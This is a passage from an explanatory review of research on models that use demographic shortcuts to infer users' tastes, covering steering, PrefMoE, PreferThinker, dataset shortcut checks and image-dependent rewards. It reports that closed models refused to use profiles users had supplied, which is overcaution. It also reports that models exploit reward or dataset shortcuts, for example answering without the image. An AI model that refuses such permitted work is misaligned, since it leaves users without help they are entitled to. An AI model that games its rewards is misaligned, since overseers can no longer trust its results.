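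Removing the shortcut may not explain the whole improvement. On AgeDB, the error fell more for people the models had identified correctly, as we would expect if recognition was the problem. But the best result came from a combination in which none of the photos had produced activations typical of a familiar face. Steering may also have corrected a more general error in Gemma 3's estimates, such as a tendency to guess too old or too young.

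The method adds almost no computing time, but it requires access to a model's activations, so outside developers can't use it on closed models. Imgrund and colleagues expect the same shortcut in judgements of height, weight and gender, though they tested only age.

### Correcting a model's picture of the user

Neplenbroek and colleagues steered text-only models that had inferred the wrong identity from a user's interests, for example after a man talked about designing clothes. They used their existing probes, which predict the user's apparent group from the model's activations. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a chosen factor and added the result to the activations in some layers.

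They then asked for things such as a story about the user's favourite hobby, and counted the answers that mentioned only the user's stated gender. The table shows results for conversations in which women had discussed stereotypically male topics and men had discussed stereotypically female ones.

| Model | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 81.4% |
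| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 86.6% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.2% | 91.7% | 32.2% | 83.0% |

After steering, Gemma and Llama no longer mentioned the wrong gender, which they had done in 3 to 9 per cent of their answers to these users. But Llama also mentioned non-binary users' stated gender about 8 points less often, and Hispanic users' stated ethnicity less often.

The strength of the push matters too. The researchers used a factor of 200 for Gemma. In one conversation, a factor of 500 produced broken sentences, and a stronger push made the model repeat the same few words about a "son". At 500, the story also described the user as a man who dealt in "facts and figures", though he had talked about clothing design. This is only one example, but it suggests that steering towards a gender can bring in stereotypes about that gender. Counting how often an answer mentions the right group wouldn't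 reveal this.

Most users never state their race or gender, so the researchers also tried steering towards "no information", which worked much less well. The share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender fell by 5.5 to 7.1 percentage points, but other stereotyped mentions increased. After stereotypically Asian topics, Llama's answers mentioned that group in 32.3 per cent of cases, up from 25.7. After stereotypically Black topics, OLMo's figure rose from 32.5 to 43.8 per cent. Steering may work better with a stated identity because it is a more definite target than an unknown one.

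Successful steering might stop a model from answering as if a male user interested in fashion were a woman, but it wouldn't provide any information about what he likes. The model would still have to base its recommendations on his interest in fashion.

### Asking the user or declining to guess

When the evidence is weak, a model could ask the user a question instead of guessing. Suppose a wrong holiday recommendation is ten times as bad for the user as an unnecessary question. If the answer would settle the matter, the model should ask whenever its guess has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. For a user in her sixties whose age group prefers the beach to a trek by 70 to 30, guessing the beach has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If her album raises the probability that she prefers a trek to 75 per cent, guessing a trek still has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so the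 model should ask in both cases.

Asking people only when the risk of error is high depends on the model's probabilities being roughly right. A model that wrongly estimates that 95 per cent of older people prefer the beach would calculate only a 5 per cent risk of error and never ask them, so the people it misjudges most would have no chance to correct it.

In one study, a language model interviewed people about their taste in images, and the resulting system predicted their ratings better than other people did. This offers some support for asking users what they like. But an interview takes more of a user's time than a single question, and most requests for a recommendation wouldn't justify one.

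Ridoy and colleagues included a limited form of declining to answer in their method that combined rules with a panel. The model had to test each rule on four photos whose human ratings it couldn't see, and the rule had to be right on at least three. If the rule failed, the model revised it once and tried four new photos. After a second failure, the model predicted no age difference. This happened on 23 of the 300 photos, or 8 per cent.

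The test was lenient. If a worthless rule is right on each photo half the time, it has a 5 in 16 chance of passing one round, and its chance of passing at least one of two rounds is:

1 − (11/16)² ≈ 0.53

About half of such rules would therefore pass. The actual rules passed the first round on 74 per cent of the photos, so many of them contained real information, though much of it may have been about pleasantness. A stricter test would have made the model decline more often, but it would also have rejected some useful rules.

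Declining to answer is a mistake when the user has already supplied the answer, as with the closed models that refused to use the profiles in *MMPB*. A refusal also doesn't show that a model is ignoring an attribute. After users had stated their race and then discussed topics associated with another race, OLMo correctly answered "What is my race?" less than 5 per cent of the time. Yet it mentioned the stated race in 12 to 56 per cent of its answers to indirect requests, such as a request for a story. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model has inferred their identity and should control whether the inference affects its answers.

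## Training a model to use evidence about the individual

A developer has to apply prompts and activation steering to every request, whereas training may make a correction permanent. But training can also teach the shortcut it is meant to remove, because the shortcut often gives the right answer.

### Why training favours common answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives the model questions with their correct answers and adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, averaged over all the questions. Suppose 90 of the 100 users in a training set prefer the beach to a trek. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns to give "beach" a probability of 0.9 for everyone, the loss falls to 0.33:

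−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

The model has removed more than half of the loss by learning a single number, without using anyone's album. Learning to read the albums could remove the rest, but it is much harder and would change the answer for only ten users.

Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

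advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model answers "beach" every time for a user who prefers treks, all its answers are wrong and every advantage is zero, so it learns nothing from that user. Such questions are common. In *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM on geometry problems. Only 40 to 50 per cent of the questions in a batch produced a useful signal, mostly because the model got all its answers to the others wrong.

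### A shared average and a personal offset

Lyu and colleagues designed PrefMoE to stop common preferences from swamping rare ones. It represents each user's taste in each of five areas, such as travel or fashion, as a list of numbers with two parts:

*z*(user, area) = *z̄*(area) + Δ(user, area)

Here *z̄* is the average over the training users, and Δ is the user's offset from that average. If the average for travel is (0.8, 0.1) and one user's taste is (0.2, 0.9), her offset is (−0.6, +0.8).

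This split doesn't guarantee that the offsets contain useful information, so the researchers add a loss that gives rare preferences extra weight. For each picture and question, the model computes activations for every user in a training batch. It then measures how similar one user's activations are to the others', and *p* is the share of that similarity that comes from users with the same preference. The loss for that user and area is:

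−(1 − ρ)^η × (1 − *p*) × ln *p*

The loss falls as users with the same taste become more alike than users with different tastes. In the formula, ρ is how common the user's preference is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η sets how much rarity matters. With η = 2, a preference with ρ = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81 and one with ρ = 0.6 has a weight of 0.16, so the rarer preference counts about five times as much.

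The researchers also add 50 invented users who combine the tastes of real ones, such as one person's liking for treks and another's for museums. These invented users have no questions of their own and appear only in the comparison of activations, where they give the model more combinations of tastes to tell apart.

A further penalty keeps the offsets distinct:

penalty = average of cos²(Δ*f*, Δ*g*) + average of cos²(Δ*f*, *z̄f*)

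The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The first average covers all pairs of areas *f* and *g*, and the second covers each offset paired with the shared average for its area. The penalty is zero when a user's offsets are at right angles to each other and to the shared averages.

### Adapters and routing

Instead of full fine-tuning, PrefMoE uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small additions that leave the model's original parameters alone. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input *x* by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

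output = W*x* + BA*x*

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, which PrefMoE uses, B and A together contain about 0.5 million, or 3 per cent as many.

PrefMoE has a preference adapter for each of the five areas and two profile adapters, one for the user's pictures and one for the written description. A small trained component called a router sets their weights according to the picture, the question and the user. "Is she in this photo?" should give more weight to the profile adapters, and "Would she enjoy this trip?" to the travel adapter. The router changes the model's activations *h* to:

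*h* + γ₁ × (profile update) + γ₂ × (preference update)

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1, and each update is a weighted average of the outputs of its adapters.

The total loss is the sum of the preference terms, the ordinary loss on answers, and a profile loss. The profile loss brings the representations of a user's pictures and description closer together and keeps the representations of different users apart.

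### What each part of PrefMoE added

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PrefMoE answered 67.3 per cent of preference questions correctly, compared with 44.1 per cent after full fine-tuning. The collapse rate, the share of questions on which the model wrongly attributed a more popular taste to the user, was 12.3 per cent with PrefMoE and 34.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The first row of the table shows a version that only stores a representation of each user, and each later row adds one part.

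| Version | Preference accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored representation only | 41.2% | 60.3% |
| + profile learning | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| + extra weight for rare preferences | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| + invented users | 62.5% | 22.8% |
| + penalty on overlapping offsets | 64.7% | 14.6% |
| + router | 67.3% | 12.3% |

Profile learning helped most, although it uses the user's pictures and description rather than their preferences. *MMPB* assigned preferences at random, so a user's pictures shouldn't reveal them. Profile learning may help the model tell the 50 users apart, which would make it easier to recall each user's preferences.

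The extra weight for rare preferences raised accuracy but barely changed the collapse rate, which fell from 33.3 to 32.9 per cent, a difference equivalent to one question. The invented users and the penalty on overlap reduced collapse much more. However, the researchers added the parts in a fixed order, so each might have a different effect without the ones before it.

PrefMoE also improved accuracy on common preferences almost as much as on rare ones. Accuracy on the rarest preferences rose from 28 per cent with full fine-tuning to 53 per cent with PrefMoE, and on the most common from 50 to 73 per cent, so the gap shrank only from 22 to 20 percentage points.

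PrefMoE's improvement can't come entirely from saying "no" more often, which could by itself lower a model's collapse rate. PrefMoE got about 174 more of the 750 preference questions right than the fully fine-tuned model, but made only about 48 fewer collapse errors. To test whether PrefMoE depended on the names of the five areas, Lyu and colleagues removed them and merged each user's preferences into one paragraph. It still did better than full fine-tuning.

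The method improved eight other models. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on preferences, with a collapse rate of 11.0 per cent. After ten turns of conversation, this accuracy fell to 58.1 per cent.

### Fifty known users

When PrefMoE answers, it receives a user's identifier and looks up the representation it learned for that user during training, whereas the fully fine-tuned models had the user's profile in their prompts. The results show that a model can store 50 people's tastes and keep them distinct, but not that it can use evidence about someone new.

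Changes in users' tastes are also a problem. Lyu and colleagues ran ten updates, each changing the preferences of a different tenth of the users. PrefMoE's overall accuracy fell from 67.5 to 60.7 per cent but stayed above that of TG-LLaVA, the comparison system.

The preferences were all explicit. A second test, on other data, covered 20 users and had 100 questions about food and fashion, only half of them about preferences. PrefMoE again did best, but 50 questions are too few for a precise score.

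Lyu and colleagues warn that a model could still learn demographic shortcuts from portraits or profiles. Their main test is unlikely to reveal this, because the users in it have random tastes. Real people's tastes vary somewhat with age and gender, so the same training on real users might teach a model to guess their tastes from their faces.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a model that, for a new user, starts from 15 images the user has rated and blends the representations of five users from its training set. The model predicted individual ratings better than models of general taste did. But it also takes a demographic profile as input, so part of its advantage could come from demographics. Removing only that profile would show how much the ratings contribute.

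### Writing a taste profile before choosing

In *PreferThinker*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose between two new images based on images a user had liked and disliked. The model first writes a profile of the user's taste in art style, colour, medium, saturation and detail. It then scores both new images on each of these and picks the one with the higher total.

Since few real people have rated enough images, the researchers simulated 80,000 users. They gave each one random likes and dislikes and used an image generator to make matching pictures. Training had two stages:

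1. Supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 worked answers, which Claude 3.7 wrote with the true profile and the correct choice in its prompt.
2. GRPO on 20,000 users without worked answers. The model wrote six responses for each user.

The reward in the second stage was:

reward = 0.7 × profile similarity + 0.3 × correct format + 1.0 × correct choice

Profile similarity compares the wording of the written profile with that of the true profile, and compares images generated from each. The format and choice terms are either 0 or 1.

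The table gives accuracy on simulated users whose profiles weren't in the training data, and on real users from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore is a model of general taste that isn't given the user's earlier images.

| Model | Simulated, one taste | Simulated, several tastes | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 72.0% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 90.2% | 86.0% | 64.9% |
| PreferThinker | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.7% |
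| PickScore | 51.2% | 56.4% | 67.9% |

PickScore was close to chance on the simulated users, so general taste did little to predict their choices, and PreferThinker must have used the images each user had liked and disliked. On real users, PickScore did best, partly because it had been trained on Pick-a-Pic. Xu and colleagues note that the correct answers in this set reflect general preferences even when grouped by user. PreferThinker's gain of 7.7 points on real users is therefore weak evidence that it learned to predict individual taste.

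### Does the written profile drive the choice?

Adding a reward for a good profile raised profile accuracy from 72.5 to 78.6 per cent and choice accuracy from 90.4 to 92.0 per cent for simulated users with several tastes whose profiles were in the training data. This seems to support the idea that the profile matters.

But choices had already improved without better profiles. For the same users, reinforcement learning with only the format and choice rewards had raised choice accuracy from 81.2 to 90.4 per cent, while profile accuracy fell from 73.9 to 72.5 per cent. PreferThinker can evidently also choose well without writing a profile, since it averaged 93.2 per cent on simulated users when it answered directly, compared with about 94.5 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning.

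Training a model to produce good user profiles may improve even the choices it makes without them. Replacing a user's written profile with another user's before the model scores the images would show whether the profile affects the choice.

### Searching the training data for simple rules

Developers can also check training data for shortcuts before using it. Zhong, Lai and colleagues did this in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. Their questions resemble preference questions because the answer depends on a particular person's state of mind.

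The researchers became suspicious when a model they had trained did better on harder questions. In the dataset Hi-ToM, characters move objects and leave rooms. A hard question might ask where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan, the first person named, left. A model can use this rule to get 99 per cent of the hardest questions right without reasoning about the other characters.

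They then developed a way to search for such rules:

1. Take a varied sample of questions with their answers.
2. Ask a language model to suggest simple rules that might predict the answers.
3. Turn each rule into a short program and run it on other questions.
4. Flag the dataset if a rule scores at least 20 points above random guessing or the most common answer, whichever is higher, and the difference is statistically significant.

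They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option or its overlap with the story, predict which answer is correct. Together, the two checks flagged four of eight datasets. In one of them, FANToM, some questions have an option saying the text "does not provide" the information, and the other option is always correct. A similar search of a preference dataset might find that "beach" is usually the correct answer when a photo shows someone with grey hair.

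Training on a flagged dataset gave misleading results. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62 per cent to between 94 and 96 per cent on ExploreToM, but fell from 43.6 to about 35 per cent on Hi-ToM, so what it had learned didn't transfer. The drop is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning, because Hi-ToM also has strong shortcuts.

### Reinforcement learning on the remaining datasets

On the four datasets that passed the checks, Zhong and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, having the model write out its reasoning before answering in the GRPO runs. GRPO did better on all four. On OpenToM, a set of written stories, it scored 89.1 per cent and supervised fine-tuning scored 83.1. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning scored 78.7 per cent, so the reasoning was an important part of the gain. Comparing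 GRPO with supervised training on written reasoning would show how much reinforcement learning itself contributes.

To test whether the models used the decisive detail, the researchers had GPT-5 make small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy on OpenToM fell by 17.1 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 7.9 points after GRPO. From the two scores, one can calculate the smallest possible share of correctly answered stories that the model also got right after the change:

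(0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 ≈ 0.79

For supervised fine-tuning, the minimum is 0.59. A rule that ignores the changed word would fail on one story in each pair.

A dataset can pass the shortcut checks even if a model doesn't need every kind of evidence in it. On MMToM, which combines videos with written descriptions, a model trained with GRPO scored 83.3 per cent with both and 78.5 per cent with only the text. The researchers acknowledge that their search may have missed some shortcuts, and their threshold would allow a rule that scores 15 points above the baseline.

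### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

Reinforcement learning can make VLMs better at answering without the image. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B with GRPO, its accuracy without the images rose during training. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking with Deltas* that removing the images barely lowered the scores of a model trained with GRPO. When the model was trained with a related method, DAPO, removing them raised accuracy on some tests.

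Huang and colleagues made two changes to training and one to how the model answers. They removed the answer options so that the model couldn't guess among them. When all its answers were wrong, they gave it the first steps of a correct solution. To make it rely more on the picture, they had the trained model score each possible next token with and without the image, then combined the scores:

corrected score = score with image + 0.8 × (score with image − score without image)

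Suppose a VLM scores "beach" at 2.0 and "trek" at 1.8 with a user's album, but 2.5 and 1.0 without it. The corrected scores are 1.6 for "beach" and 2.44 for "trek", so the answer changes from "beach" to "trek". The correction strengthens any effect the album has, including any effect of the user's face if it appears in the album.

Across seven geometry tests, ordinary GRPO scored 33.9 per cent on average. Adding hints raised this to 37.6 per cent, and adding the correction for ignoring images raised it further to 38.6 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from the hints, which made hard questions useful for training.

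Gao and colleagues instead changed the training objective to reward the model for responding differently when they hid random parts of the image and similarly when they added noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 69.7 per cent on ten tests, compared with 65.4 per cent after ordinary GRPO. This is a useful gain, but the added objective rewards any change in the response, even if the hidden part was irrelevant.

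A penalty can also make a model less accurate. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained one VLM on questions about videos and penalised correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers from 91 to 48 per cent, but accuracy fell from 82 to 55 per cent.

Xu suggests that the lost accuracy came from shortcuts, but the reward could also explain it. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0.1. With the weaker penalty of 1 point, a correct answer that stayed the same when the evidence changed earned nothing, so the model could earn more by answering wrongly. Some questions may also have the same correct answer whatever the order of the frames. A fair penalty would apply only when changing the evidence should change the answer.

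The penalty's effect also depended on when Xu introduced it. Without a penalty, the share of unchanged answers jumped after about 16 to 24 training steps. Introducing the weaker penalty before the jump reduced this share to 60 per cent, but introducing it afterwards left the share between 78 and 88 per cent.

### Using an image and learning from it

A model that needs images to answer well may not have learned to do so from images during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained some models on geometry problems with the pictures replaced by grey rectangles, then tested them with the real pictures. For a VLM with 3 billion parameters, training with real pictures raised accuracy by 23.8 points, and training with grey rectangles raised it by 12.5. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training with grey rectangles produced 78 per cent of the gain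 from training with real pictures. The smaller model's gains nearly disappeared when it was tested without pictures.

The researchers then built tasks that a model can't solve from the text. One task shows labelled points on a grid and asks for the horizontal position of the lowest point. In a matching picture, that point has moved sideways, so the same question has a different answer. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded grids rose from 42.5 to 87.5 per cent. In a comparison after 30 steps, training with grey pictures produced essentially none of the gain.

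Ye and colleagues found that adding a shortcut to the training data weakened learning. When they put a caption containing the answer beside each training picture, the model earned almost full reward, but its accuracy on pictures without captions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 when it trained without the captions. A preference model trained with written profiles might similarly learn to copy a stated taste without learning to recognise it in photos.

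Training only on such tasks lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9 to 41.9 per cent. When the tasks made up a third of the training questions, that accuracy stayed at about its original level, and training still produced over 80 per cent of the gain. All of the tasks used points on grids, so the approach still needs testing on natural photos.

The grey-picture control answers a question that the other studies' main tests leave open. The rewritten stories show that a model responds to a decisive detail, but they don't show which part of the training taught it to do so. PreferThinker's results on simulated users show that the model uses the users' images, but it could already do this to some extent before training. PrefMoE's gains depend on information about individual users that the model learned in advance.

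A developer could apply the control to preference questions by training one copy of a model with users' albums and another with blank pictures instead. Both copies would then see new users' albums and answer questions about those users, on a test that balances items that fit stereotypes with items that contradict them. If accuracy rose from 60 to 80 per cent in the first copy and from 60 to 74 per cent in the second, the first copy could have gained 14 of its 20 percentage points without learning anything from the albums.
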